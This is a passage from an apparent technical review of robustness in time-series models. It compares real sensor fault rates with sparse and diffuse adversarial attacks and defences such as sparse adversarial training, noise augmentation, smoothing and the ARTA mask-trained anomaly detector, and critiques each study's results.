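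Real sensors can also have several faults at once. Attarha and Förster (2024), in *Sensing the Unknowns*, recorded cheap air-quality sensors that had aged, been contaminated by soil, or been overheated by the researchers. They found offset, gain error and noise occurring together, and one degraded humidity sensor's readings fitted no single fault type. Ni describes a similar mixture in sensors with failing batteries, whose readings can jump, stick and drift in the same episode.

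### How often faults occur

Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan (2010), in *Sensor Faults*, searched four deployments for three types of fault: single-reading spikes, stretches of unusually high variance, and stretches of constant, abnormal values. The table combines the last two as "long faults" because Sharma and colleagues did not separate them in the two deployments where these faults were common.

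| Deployment | Spikes | Long faults | Missing readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SensorScope: 64 weather stations, six months, one reading every 30 seconds | About 0.01% of readings | None found | Not reported |
| Intel lab: 54 devices, five weeks, every 30 seconds | Six in total | Close to 20% of readings | About half |
| Great Duck Island: 15 devices, three months, every 5 minutes | Up to about 1 reading in 2,000 | Two devices, about 100 readings each | Over 60% on at least 18 days, for every device |
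| Lake Fulmor: nine buoys, about a day, every 10 seconds | None reported | Four buoys, up to 35% of readings | Not reported |

Spikes were the main fault at the weather stations and on Great Duck Island, but they affected very few readings. Long faults had only a few causes and spoiled far more data. At the Intel lab, batteries ran down in the last days of the deployment. At Lake Fulmor, a faulty circuit board made chlorophyll sensors report four to five times the true concentration.

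Where Sharma and colleagues reported missing readings, these outnumbered both kinds of fault and were unevenly spread. Each Great Duck Island device lost more than 10% of its readings on at least 56 days, and more than 60% on at least 18 days. Dropouts in the aerospace literature are clustered too. In the cases Balaban and colleagues collected, an intermittent sensor typically dropped out eight times within a stretch covering about 23% of the record.

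The counts understate some long faults because Sharma and colleagues left out calibration errors, which they could not reliably detect without a reference instrument. These errors can affect every reading in a deployment while the data still show a normal daily rhythm, so the absence of long faults at the weather stations doesn't show that every thermometer there was accurate.

The share of data counted as faulty also depends on how a fault is defined. Ni cites an analysis of a Great Duck Island deployment that classified between 3% and 60% of each sensor's data as faulty, far above the spike rates in the table. In another deployment, on a redwood tree, researchers could use only 49% of the data.

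Researchers draw the boundary between noise and structured faults differently. Sharma and colleagues describe the Intel lab failures as a combination of noise and constant faults, and plot them under the heading of noise. Ni examined temperature readings from two of the same devices and describes a sudden jump, after which each sensor stuck at one value for the rest of the deployment. Training a model on Gaussian noise does not expose it to this kind of failure.

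### Duration compared with the window

A 100-reading window covers 17 minutes at Lake Fulmor's sampling rate, 50 minutes at the Intel lab's and just over eight hours at Great Duck Island's. Spikes are localized within the window at all three sites, but most of the long faults are not. One chlorophyll sensor at Lake Fulmor was stuck for about 5.6 hours, or about 2,000 readings, and the Intel lab faults lasted for days.

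If a model's window moves forward one reading at a time, the stuck chlorophyll sensor affects about 2,100 windows. About 90% of them contain no healthy reading from that sensor, and only about 20, or 1%, contain ten or fewer bad readings. A perturbation model that allows changes to ten time steps therefore covers only the windows at the beginning and end of this fault. Drift and bias last longer, and a window may never include their onset.

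A perturbation model that allows arbitrary values in one channel describes these windows much better, but it fails when faults in several sensors have a common cause. Sharma and colleagues report no correlation between faults across their datasets, except in the Intel lab, where devices ran out of power at about the same time. Sensors can also saturate together. Ni shows two light sensors on the same wall of that lab reaching the same maximum reading in the middle of each day. This is less harmful than a random stuck value, because a maximum reading still indicates bright light.

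Spikes affect a larger share of windows than of readings, especially when a model takes input from many sensors. At a rate of 0.01% of readings, a 100-reading window from one sensor has about a 1% chance of containing a spike. If one model takes readings from all 64 weather stations and the spikes are independent, nearly half of its windows contain at least one.

### Frequency and harm

The two linear models from the theory section give a rough estimate of how these rates affect accuracy. Suppose spikes of size a affect 0.01% of readings, as at the weather stations, and a constant offset of the same size affects 20%, the share of faulty readings at the Intel lab. Suppose also that the model's clean errors average zero. In the model that returns the last reading, the spikes add 0.0001a² to the mean squared error and the offset adds about 0.2a², or 2,000 times as much. In the model that averages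 100 readings, the offset adds about 200,000 times as much as the spikes, because each spike moves the output by only a/100.

Very large spikes can reverse this ranking. Ni shows a humidity record in which software inserted the codes −888 and −999 to mark communication and logging problems. In the half hour before another outlier in that record, the raw readings averaged 1,818 with a standard deviation of 15, so a value of −999 would be almost 190 standard deviations from that average. If such codes made up 0.01% of readings, they would add about 3.6 to the last-step model's mean squared error, measured in squared standard deviations, while an offset of three standard deviations on 20% of readings would add 1.8.

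Very large spikes are the easiest fault to remove before the data reach a model. A range check catches error codes. At the weather stations, a method that compared each reading with a statistical forecast found about 97% of the spikes and raised false alarms on 0.02% of readings. But at the Intel lab, the same family of methods missed at least two thirds of the faulty readings. The best version, which forecast a day ahead, caught 90% of them on the first day but did poorly once the faults had lasted longer than the daily cycle. In a system with basic input checks, the faults that reach the model are therefore more likely to be persistent and plausible than large and brief.

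People who maintain river sensors seem to share this view. *A framework for automated anomaly detection in high frequency water-quality data* (2018) ranks anomalies by how urgently users need to detect them. It gives persistent values second priority, especially during high flows, and one kind of single-point anomaly very low priority. In aerospace, intermittent faults are an important exception. Balaban and colleagues report that these faults, which can be brief, cause many problems in real systems and are the hardest to track.

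In the literature that Balaban and colleagues reviewed, excess noise was typically 20% of the signal's normal peak-to-peak range and reached as high as 250%. Bias was typically 20% of the nominal value, and drift typically reached 29% by the end of the record. Averaging cancels much of the noise if it is independent. Ni advises keeping noisy data if they still follow the true signal, but discarding most stuck data.

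These records only partly support the claim that localized, structured faults are the main cause of failure. Brandt and colleagues argue that real failures are rarely as simple as Gaussian noise or complete dropout, and are often subtle, structured and correlated over time. The long faults fit that description, though complete dropout was common in two of the four networks. Most of the damaged data came from faults that were confined to particular channels or groups of channels but lasted a long time. Brief faults were the most common type only when counted as separate events, and only in some deployments.

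The case that independent noise does little harm is stronger than the case that it is rare. Stretches of high variance contributed to the failures at both the Intel lab and Lake Fulmor, but the counts don't show how much of the damage was independent from one reading to the next. The counts also leave out the ordinary noise of healthy sensors, which is present in every window. A model that handles this noise badly will make larger errors all the time, even when there is no fault to record.

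No published fault rate applies to every system. Windmann and colleagues chose the fault severities in their benchmark for comparability rather than from field prevalence, and the most harmful type of fault differs between their datasets. An engineer has to weight such results by the faults logged in their own system. A network with reliable power and regular calibration may resemble the weather stations, where isolated spikes are the main concern. A network that runs on aging batteries is more likely to resemble the Intel lab, where it is useful to prepare for sensors whose readings are wrong or missing throughout the window.

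## Attack experiments on time-series models

Many faults in the sensor records leave one channel or a group of channels wrong for the whole window. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, tested defences against the same pattern of damage, but with values chosen by an attacker. They compared sparse adversarial training with two simpler methods, noise augmentation and randomized smoothing, on the same forecasting model. Their paper is an early direct test of whether the simpler methods already protect against sparse worst-case changes.

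### An attack through related series

The model, DeepVAR, is a recurrent network that takes the recent history of ten related series and outputs a probability distribution over their future values. On hourly data, it forecasts the next 24 hours from the previous 96. The attacker tries to distort the forecast for one or two target series without changing their history. For example, a trader might move the prices of a few stocks to mislead a forecast for another. The attacker may change up to κ of the other series, at every time step, by as much as half the largest value in the window. The attack is therefore sparse across series but not over time.

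Liu and colleagues built two versions of the attack. The deterministic one runs PGD on all the series at once, adds up the absolute changes in each, keeps the κ series with the largest totals and undoes the rest. This is a rough method, because PGD optimized the remaining changes together with the ones that are undone.

The probabilistic attack uses a "sparse layer", a trainable component that draws random perturbations. It changes series i with probability

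$$r_i = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt d}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\gamma_i}}{\sqrt{\sum_j \gamma_j}}$$

where d is the number of series and the γ's are positive weights that the layer learns. These probabilities add up to at most κ, so on average no more than κ series change, though a single draw can exceed the limit. For each series it changes, the layer draws the perturbation from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and variance depend on the window. Training the layer adjusts the choice of series and the size of the changes together, which the deterministic attack cannot do.

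The same layer generates the perturbations for sparse adversarial training. The layer is trained to increase the forecaster's squared error, alternating with steps in which the forecaster is trained to assign higher probability to the true future despite the perturbations. Liu and colleagues set the layer's limit to five series in every run. They also let it perturb the target series, since a defender doesn't know which forecast an attacker will target.

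For noise augmentation, they multiplied each value by one plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their smoothing defence trains on the same noise, so any difference between the two is due to averaging forecasts.

### Results on traffic data

The Traffic dataset records the hourly occupancy of car lanes in San Francisco. The table gives the loss under the deterministic attack. The loss compares nine quantiles of the forecast distribution with the true value, and lower is better.

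| Limit on attacked series | No defence | Noise | Smoothing | Sparse training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| 1 | 0.219 | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.215 | 0.188 | 0.189 | 0.169 |
| 5 | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.265 | 0.169 |
| 7 | 0.362 | 0.360 | 0.354 | 0.178 |
| 9 | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |

Under the largest attack, sparse training gave less than half the loss of any alternative. Noise and smoothing beat the undefended model only because they started from a lower loss. The attack raised the loss by 0.24 for the undefended model, 0.25 with noise and 0.27 with smoothing, but only 0.01 with sparse training.

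Sparse training was somewhat less accurate on clean data than noise training and smoothing, though all three defences improved on ordinary training. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022), which tested noise training and smoothing on single series, also suggests that training with noise can improve forecasts on clean data.

Sparse training has its largest advantage when the attacker can change the most series. Two of the ten series were targets, so a limit of nine let the attacker change all eight others. When the attacker could change only one series, the attack did not harm even the undefended model, and noise and smoothing both had a lower loss than sparse training. These results support sparse training as a defense against large changes to most of the series more than against one bad sensor.

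The sparsely trained model's loss barely changes as the attack grows, possibly because the model learned to rely less on the related series. A forecaster that used only the target's own history would be immune to this attack, and would be a useful baseline for judging how much sparse training adds. It would give no protection if the target's own sensor failed, a case the experiment does not test.

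### Other datasets and a second forecaster

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on hourly electricity use, New York taxi rides and daily views of Wikipedia pages. Each cell in the next table gives the loss without an attack, then the loss when the attacker may change every series except the targets.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | Noise | Smoothing | Sparse training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, probabilistic | 0.23 → 0.41 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.15 → 0.34 | 0.18 → 0.19 |
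| Electricity, deterministic | 0.29 → 0.83 | 0.23 → 0.84 | 0.22 → 0.83 | 0.22 → 0.75 |
| Electricity, probabilistic | 0.29 → 1.03 | 0.24 → 0.81 | 0.22 → 0.89 | 0.23 → 0.65 |
| Taxi, deterministic | 1.21 → 2.56 | 1.21 → 2.55 | 1.26 → 2.54 | 1.04 → 2.24 |
| Taxi, probabilistic | 1.21 → 2.48 | 1.25 → 2.12 | 1.22 → 2.24 | 1.05 → 1.49 |
| Wiki, deterministic | 0.16 → 0.63 | 0.09 → 0.44 | 0.08 → 0.45 | 0.23 → 0.22 |
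| Wiki, probabilistic | 0.17 → 0.85 | 0.08 → 0.51 | 0.08 → 0.27 | 0.24 → 0.29 |

Sparse training has the lowest loss under attack in every row but the last, although the gain is often small or comes with a higher clean loss. On Taxi, the deterministic attack roughly doubles its loss, as it does the undefended model's, so sparse training is more accurate but no more robust in relative terms. On Wiki, its clean loss is almost three times that of smoothing, which an operator who expected attacks or failures to be rare would probably not accept.

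Smaller attacks gave mixed results on Electricity. When the probabilistic attack could change up to three series, the sparsely trained model had a loss of 0.808, worse than the undefended model's 0.725, while smoothing did best at 0.458. Raising the limit to five lowered the sparsely trained model's loss to 0.527. An attacker with the higher limit could still have changed only three series, so the drop suggests that the search failed to find more damaging perturbations or that the results vary a lot by chance. The reported spread is wide for both losses, at ±0.284 with three series and ±0.161 with five.

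The ranking on Electricity also depends on the error measure. Under the deterministic attack, sparse training had the lowest quantile loss when the attacker could change five or more series, but the largest percentage error in its average forecast. When all nine other series were under attack, that error was 125%, compared with 101% without a defence and 91% with noise training. Noise training would therefore have been better for a grid operator who uses only the average forecast.

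Sparse training failed most clearly on Informer, a transformer that forecasts single values instead of a distribution. On Traffic under the largest attack, the mean squared error was 2.18 with sparse training, 1.31 without a defence, 0.83 with noise and 0.81 with smoothing. When the forecast horizon was 168 hours instead of 24, sparse training did slightly better than no defence under the largest attack, at 1.18 against 1.21. Liu and colleagues reused their DeepVAR settings, so better tuning might have helped. Even so, an engineer can't assume that the Traffic result carries over to another architecture.

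The noise may also have been too weak for a fair comparison. Its standard deviation was 10% of each value, while the attacker could shift a value by half the largest reading in the window. Liu and colleagues also tried 30% noise on the Electricity dataset. Smoothing then had a loss of 0.73 under the largest deterministic attack, slightly below sparse training's 0.75. But its loss on clean data rose to 0.31, above the undefended model's 0.29.

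The experiment includes neither global adversarial training nor random masking of whole series, so it can't separate the effect of the adversarial search from the effect of training on inputs with half the channels badly corrupted. Channel dropout provides similar training with almost no extra computation.

### A bound for smoothed forecasts

Liu and colleagues proved a guarantee for smoothed forecasts. Let G(r) be the probability that the smoothed forecast lies at or below the thresholds r, one for each forecast value, and let G_δ(r) be the same probability after a perturbation δ. Then, for any thresholds,

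$$|G(r) - G_\delta(r)| \le \frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

A small change to the input can therefore shift the forecast distribution only slightly, whichever series it affects. This guarantee covers several series at once and perturbations of any size, unlike the earlier one in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*.

In practice the guarantee is useful only for small perturbations. With ten series and σ = 0.1, the bound reaches 1 at a perturbation of length 0.03, where it rules nothing out because no probability can change by more than 1. A standard result on overlapping Gaussian distributions gives a tighter limit of 2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the normal distribution function, but even this allows a change of 0.99 at a length of 0.5. One series shifted by 0.1 for 96 hours has a length of about 1, so neither bound usefully limits the effect of a sensor that stays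 wrong for the whole window. The theorem also assumes noise of fixed size, whereas the experiments scaled the noise to each value.

### Augmentation and global adversarial training

Han compared low-compute augmentations with PGD training on time-series classifiers across 128 datasets. Without a defence, the InceptionTime network had a clean accuracy of 82.3%. Each augmentation lowered it, to 81.3% with a filter that averages neighboring readings, 77.9% with random zeros, 77.3% with jitter (uniform noise on randomly chosen points), 75.9% with Gaussian noise and 75.2% with zeroed segments. The filter smooths the signal itself, so it has little in common with randomized smoothing.

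Han tested the augmentations under attack only in combination. The stronger combination averages the outputs of six networks, one trained with each augmentation and one trained without any. It had higher accuracy than PGD training under five of six attacks, took less than a third of the training time and raised clean accuracy to 83.9%. Under the PGD attack, accuracy was 55.9% for the combination, 53.8% for PGD training and 43.7% for the undefended network. PGD training was more accurate by about three percentage points under the remaining attack, a version of PGD without the random start.

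These results are good evidence that an ensemble can compete with adversarial training, but weak evidence for any single augmentation. Han did not include an ensemble of six ordinary networks, which might also have beaten the one adversarially trained network. The adversarial training was probably also weak, since its search seems to have used much smaller perturbations than the attacks did. All six attacks could change every time step by up to 0.1, so the results do not show whether random zeros or zeroed segments protect against a few large changes.

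Noise and filtering also stop different kinds of attack. *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* (2024) tested both against an attack that puts its changes in the fast-varying part of the signal. The filter removes that part, whereas added noise only masks it. By the same reasoning, a filter would not help much against drift or a constant offset, because it lets slow changes through.

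Two studies from 2026 report gains from adversarial training in which the attack can change any number of time steps. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that helps operators at CERN align devices that clean the particle beam. The network classifies two-channel readings of beam losses. The attack could make small changes to every reading, partly shared between the channels because fluctuations in the beam affect both monitors. Fine-tuning on these attacks raised accuracy under attack by up to 18.6% without lowering accuracy on clean data.

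Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, reduced a forecaster's error under attack by up to 10%. They kept the attack below an anomaly detector's alarm threshold instead of limiting its norm. This constraint suits systems with input checks, which stop obviously corrupted inputs before they reach the model.

Neither study tested its adversarially trained model on sparse changes. Han, who used only diffuse attacks, did not fill this gap, and neither did Liu and colleagues, who left out global adversarial training. These experiments therefore do not show whether global adversarial training protects a time-series model from a few large errors.

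### Changes at a few time steps

Researchers have also built attacks that are sparse in time. In *Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting*, a 2025 workshop paper, Liu and Jiang attacked TimeGPT, a dedicated forecasting model, and forecasters built on language models. Changing 10% of the time steps made the forecasts much worse. Perturbations found by search also harm such forecasters far more than random noise of equal size. *INTARG* (2026) describes an attack on live forecasting that concentrates on the most damaging time steps and acts only when the model is confident.

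These attacks reveal a weakness that is a clear target for sparse adversarial training, but they do not show which training method would fix it. Hojjati and Armanfard's detector, discussed in the next section, is trained against this kind of change.

The input windows in a running system overlap, which limits what any attack or fault can do. If a forecaster reads 96 steps and moves forward one step at a time, each reading appears in 96 windows. Standard attacks treat the windows separately and may assign the same reading 96 different errors, but a real sensor records only one value. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* measured the difference on a network called TimesNet, with changes of up to 10% per reading. PGD raised the squared error on Traffic by 60% when it perturbed each window separately. Keeping one of the conflicting values for each reading,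 chosen at random, reduced the increase to 3%. A search designed to find one consistent value per reading raised the error by 15%.

Attacks on separate windows therefore greatly exaggerate the harm that a single corrupted recording can do. Adversarial training on separate windows likewise prepares the model for combinations of errors that can't occur, and may reduce its accuracy on clean data. The paper reports no tests of defences, so the size of any such loss is unknown.

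Consistent perturbations can still cause lasting errors. Fink and colleagues searched for chains of overlapping windows that the classifier keeps misclassifying under one fixed perturbation, and found errors that persisted across adjacent windows. This is worse for an operator than an isolated error, because a run of identical wrong answers looks like a stable reading.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

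A defence can improve its score under attack in two ways. It can make the model less sensitive to damaged inputs, or it can make the attacker's search fail while the model stays just as sensitive. The second improvement disappears once the attacker changes the search, and it doesn't help against sensor faults, which don't depend on gradients. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on making the search fail. With attacks adapted to each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

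Random augmentation at the time of use can interfere with an attacker's search. Suppose a model averages 100 readings after setting a random half of them to zero, and an attacker may shift each reading by ε. The gradient from one run is zero for the 50 hidden readings, so a one-step attack shifts only the other 50. On the next run, about half of those are hidden, and the output moves by about ε/4. If the attacker first averages the gradient over many runs, all 100 readings shift and the output moves by ε/2, so testing with only the simpler attack would understate the model's weakness by about half.

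Han keeps the augmentations active at inference, intending their randomness to disrupt gradient-based attacks. The paper does not describe an attack that deliberately averages over random draws. However, its iterative attacks run for 1,000 steps, and they do some of this averaging if each step uses a new draw. The reported robustness may therefore be too high, but probably by less than if the paper had used only a one-step attack.

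Smoothing requires the same adjustment, because the attacker has to follow the gradient of the averaged output instead of that of a single noisy copy. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether they recomputed their attacks for each defended model or averaged the gradient over the smoothing noise. Perturbations often transfer poorly between models. In their test, a perturbation computed on a different forecaster raised the loss from 0.288 to 0.322, while one computed on the tested model raised it to 0.390. In the TimesNet experiments, the PGD changes that raised TimesNet's error by 60% left the average error of three other networks almost unchanged. A useless defence can therefore look effective if researchers reuse old perturbations on a newly trained model.

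The probabilistic attack of Liu and colleagues has another weakness as a test, because it uses the same kind of sparse layer that the sparsely trained model was trained against. The deterministic attack is more independent, and sparse training helped much less against it on Electricity and Taxi. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, one-step sparse training protected only against its own weak attack, which is a reason to trust the deterministic results more.

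Anand and Pappas found that the attack's search method can matter as much as the defence. Attacks that needed neither gradients nor access to the forecaster caused at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size. A defence that cuts the error under PGD by 10% could therefore still leave a model much less robust than the test suggests.

Fink and colleagues adapted their attack most closely to the system in use. Their classifier rescales each window to zero mean and unit standard deviation, then pads short windows with zeros. They perturbed the raw signal and computed gradients through both steps. This avoids inputs that no real signal could cause, such as changes to the added zeros, which an attack on the rescaled window can produce.

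This rescaling also changes which faults are localized. It completely removes a constant offset or a wrong gain that lasts for the whole window, but it spreads the effect of a spike to every reading. In a window of 100 readings with a standard deviation of 1, a spike of height 10 raises the standard deviation to about 1.4, so the rescaling shrinks all the other readings by almost 30%. Training on spikes added after rescaling leaves out this effect, so it is important to add training faults to the raw signal.

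## An anomaly detector trained against sparse temporal masks

Liu and colleagues' forecasting experiments used training perturbations that affected only a few series but could last for the whole window. Hojjati and Armanfard's ARTA, published in March 2026, looks for a few damaging time steps instead. It trains an anomaly detector, a model that scores how unusual each window of sensor data looks. Their paper is the most explicit argument for training on localized perturbations rather than diffuse noise.

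Hojjati and Armanfard argue that modern detectors are brittle because their scores can depend on a few readings. Independent noise, which they consider well handled already, does not single out those readings. Training against a search that targets the steps where the detector is most sensitive should make it use evidence from the whole window. The linear models in the theory section behave this way, since training on the worst spike penalizes the largest weight. Leaving noise out of training also lets a later test with noise measure robustness to a perturbation the detector was not trained on.

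### How the training works

ARTA's detector is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. It compresses a window of 100 time steps into 64 numbers. Because it trains only on normal data, it should reconstruct normal windows well and unusual ones badly, so the mean squared reconstruction error can serve as the anomaly score.

A second network, the generator, reads the same window x and returns a mask m, with one value between 0 and 1 for each time step. The same mask applies to every sensor. It produces the perturbed window

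$$\tilde x = m \odot x + (1-m)\odot B$$

where B holds each sensor's mean over the window and ⊙ multiplies value by value. A mask value of 1 keeps a time step as it is, 0 replaces it with the means, and 0.5 moves every reading halfway towards its mean.

The two networks have opposing goals. With D for the detector, the generator minimizes

$$L_G = -\lVert x - D(\tilde x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

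and the detector minimizes

$$L_D = \lVert x - D(x)\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert x - D(\tilde x)\rVert^2$$

The generator is trained to maximize the reconstruction error, subject to a penalty on the mask. The detector is trained to recover the original window from both the clean and the masked version. The weight λ is 0.01 and γ is 0.1.

The detector first trains on only clean windows for ten passes through the data. Without this warm-up, the generator could exploit trivial failures of an untrained network. For each small batch of windows in the next 100 passes, the generator adjusts its masks to the current detector, then the detector adjusts to the new masks. After training, the detector runs alone on unmasked windows, so using it takes no extra computation.

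The generator selects which time steps to perturb but not the form of the perturbation. A masked reading always lies between its true value and the sensor's mean, so training never exposes the detector to spikes. The sparse layer in the forecasting experiments could control both the location and the values. Among real faults, ARTA's masks most resemble a brief communication failure that affects every sensor at once, after which software fills the gap with averages.

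### Which way does the penalty push?

The generator's loss, as printed, conflicts with Hojjati and Armanfard's explanation of it. They write that the penalty keeps masks compact and that without it, the generator corrupts large parts of the window. But a mask value of 1 keeps a time step, so penalizing the sum of the mask values encourages the generator to replace steps. With λ = 0.01 and 100 steps, the penalty equals the average mask value, so it is 1 if the window is untouched and 0 if all of it is replaced. Replacing readings usually raises the reconstruction error too, so both terms of the loss push towards replacing most of the window.

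The paper's appendix compares ARTA to the information bottleneck, a theory of learning as compression, and describes the penalty as limiting how many steps the mask retains. This description matches the formula but contradicts the account of compact damage. If the code penalizes 1 − m, the formula has a simple error and ARTA does train on localized damage. If the code follows the formula, the full method trains on more widespread damage than the version without the penalty, and its better results would count against localization.

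In their sensitivity tests, Hojjati and Armanfard varied each weight while holding the other at its usual value. The table gives the detection score (higher is better) averaged over ten datasets.

| Value of the weight | Score when λ (sparsity) has this value | Score when γ (robustness) has this value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.001 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
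| 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

If the penalty applies to replaced steps, a huge λ should stop the generator from changing anything, and the detector should perform like one trained without a generator. The scores are consistent with this, at 0.24 for λ = 10,000 and 0.227 without a generator. But the printed formula could also explain a low score, because a huge λ would then replace every window with its means, and a detector probably learns little from trying to reconstruct a window from its means alone. Only the code behind the experiments can show which version produced the results.

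A tiny γ makes the detector ignore the masked windows, and its score falls to the level it reaches without a generator. The score falls less with a very large γ, which makes the detector neglect clean windows.

### Detection on ordinary test data

Hojjati and Armanfard tested ARTA on ten datasets from the TSB-AD benchmark, including heart recordings, server measurements, water-quality readings and data from wearable motion sensors. Liu and Paparrizos (2024) introduced TSB-AD in *The Elephant in the Room* after finding mislabeled anomalies and biased scores in earlier benchmarks.

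The main measure is VUS-PR, which combines precision (the share of flagged time steps that are anomalous) and recall (the share of anomalous time steps that are flagged) over all alarm thresholds. It also averages over several tolerance margins around each labeled anomaly, so a slightly early or late alarm still earns credit. A perfect detector scores 1. Liu and Paparrizos compared ten measures and recommended this one, partly because small shifts in timing affect it least.

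ARTA came first or tied for first on seven of the ten datasets by VUS-PR, and on five by AUC-PR, a similar measure without the tolerance margins. Its average AUC-PR was 0.414, compared with 0.397 for the next best method and 0.383 for principal component analysis, a classical linear technique that reconstructs each reading from a few main patterns of variation. Principal component analysis beat ARTA on five datasets and lost on the other five. ARTA is therefore a good detector, but a method with no robustness training can achieve most of its performance on these data.

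The averages also give a lot of weight to a few recordings. Three of the ten datasets consist of a single series, and each counts as much as SVDB, a collection of 31 heart recordings. The choice of λ and γ may inflate the scores too. Both values are the best or tied for best in the sensitivity tests, which average over the same datasets as the main results, while TSB-AD sets aside separate series for tuning. Any advantage is probably small, because neighboring values still score between 0.34 and 0.39, far above the 0.227 without a generator.

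### What the ablation separates

An ablation removes parts of a method one at a time to see how much each contributes. Hojjati and Armanfard's ablation compares four ways of training the same autoencoder. The table gives the average VUS-PR over the ten datasets and the results for four of those datasets.

| Training | Average | SVDB (heart) | LTDB (heart) | PSM (servers) | Exathlon (computing cluster) |
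|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.403 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| No sparsity penalty | 0.302 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Static generator | 0.290 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| No generator | 0.227 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.90 |

The full method has the highest score on every dataset, which makes a chance result unlikely. Its score on SVDB is more than four times the score without a generator, while the gain is 0.02 on PSM and 0.05 on Exathlon.

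The two middle rows appear to separate the effect of concentration from that of search. The version without the penalty still searches for damaging masks but has no incentive to keep them small. The static generator produces masks that do not adapt to the detector. Each does better than the other on five datasets, so neither has a clear advantage. If both comparisons were clean, they would show that concentration and search each help a little and work much better together.

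The static generator is a poor substitute for random masking, however. If its weights stay at their random starting values, its output will be about 0.5 at every step. That shrinks all readings roughly halfway towards their means, much like a wrong gain in every sensor, instead of blanking out a few steps and leaving the rest alone. The experiment therefore lacks the most important comparison for saving training compute, which is with masks of the same size and shape in random positions. If these worked as well as the full method, an engineer could drop the second network and the alternating training.

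Much of the gain could also come from damaging the input at all. An autoencoder trained only on clean windows can do well by copying its input, but it will then also copy anomalies and give them low scores. Any damage to the input makes copying a bad strategy, which could explain why even the static generator did better than no generator on eight datasets. The type of damage still matters somewhat, since the average fell from 0.403 to 0.379 when Hojjati and Armanfard filled masked steps with zeros instead of sensor means.

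All four scores come from undamaged test data. They show that training against masks helps a detector find anomalies in ordinary recordings, which is valuable, but they do not measure robustness, and a method could easily improve detection in ordinary recordings without improving robustness, or the reverse.

### A detector trained on noise

Hojjati and Armanfard did not train the same autoencoder with noise augmentation, PGD or smoothing, so their experiments can't show that they were right to leave out noise. *Just Repair* (Özer, Ebeling and Enzweiler, 2026) comes closest to that comparison. Its detector, JuRe, is a small convolutional network that learns to reconstruct clean windows from damaged ones. The damage is entirely random, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to every reading and channels masked with probability 0.05.

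JuRe averaged an AUC-PR of 0.404 on the 180 multivariate series in TSB-AD's evaluation set, second among 26 methods. When Özer and colleagues removed channel masking, the score fell to 0.380, and when they removed noise instead, it fell to 0.358. The diffuse noise therefore contributed more than the localized masking, and it improved detection on clean data, as ARTA's masks did.

JuRe's 0.404 and ARTA's 0.414 are not comparable, because JuRe's average covers more datasets and gives every series equal weight. Özer and colleagues also trained each network only once and did not test a version without any damage. Even so, their results give good reason to think that noise may still be useful in training. Combining noise with sparse masks might work better than using either alone, but neither paper tested this.

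### Tests under three kinds of noise

The robustness tests add noise to the test data and track how fast VUS-PR falls. Salt-and-pepper noise replaces between 1% and 20% of all values with the extreme minimum or maximum. Gaussian noise is independent at every step. The third kind is autocorrelated, so each noise value carries over part of the previous one:

$$n_t = 0.5\,n_{t-1} + \epsilon_t$$

Here ε is fresh Gaussian noise. Hojjati and Armanfard raised the power of the autocorrelated noise from a thousandth to a tenth of the signal's power. They averaged five runs on each of a few datasets. ARTA's score fell more slowly than the competing detectors' scores under all three kinds of noise.

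None of these disturbances appeared in training, so the results are evidence of transfer. Even salt-and-pepper noise was absent from training, because ARTA's masks only pull readings towards the mean. The Gaussian noise result is the most relevant to the choice between perturbation models, because it suggests that training on localized damage can make a detector somewhat more robust to diffuse noise, as the linear theory predicts.

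The cause of the transfer is uncertain, because the tests compare ARTA with other detectors and not with ablated versions of itself. ARTA's detector also uses spectral normalization, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input and could by itself slow the decline under noise. Running the same noise tests on the autoencoder without a generator would show how much the masks add.

Some of the results are hard to reconcile with the case for localized damage. Hojjati and Armanfard report that autocorrelated noise hurt detectors far more than salt-and-pepper noise, although it was probably smaller. For a signal with mean zero, standard deviation 1 and extremes at −3 and 3, replacing a random value with an extreme changes it by an average squared amount of 10, so corrupting 1% of values adds an energy of 0.1 per value. The strongest autocorrelated noise also has an energy of 0.1 per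 value, and salt-and-pepper noise at 20% has twenty times as much. These detectors were apparently more vulnerable to a diffuse, structured disturbance than to large random spikes. The competing detectors also lost accuracy under plain Gaussian noise, which weakens the premise that existing methods already handle it well.

Hojjati and Armanfard interpret the autocorrelated noise as drift, like that of an aging sensor. But with a coefficient of 0.5, the correlation between noise values halves at every step and is below 1% after seven. Over a 100-step window, the average of such noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 times that of a single value, compared with 0.10 for independent noise. A constant offset of the same size as that single-value deviation would move the average nearly six times as much. A coefficient of 0.99 or higher would come much closer to real drift, whose effects build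 up over a window instead of canceling.

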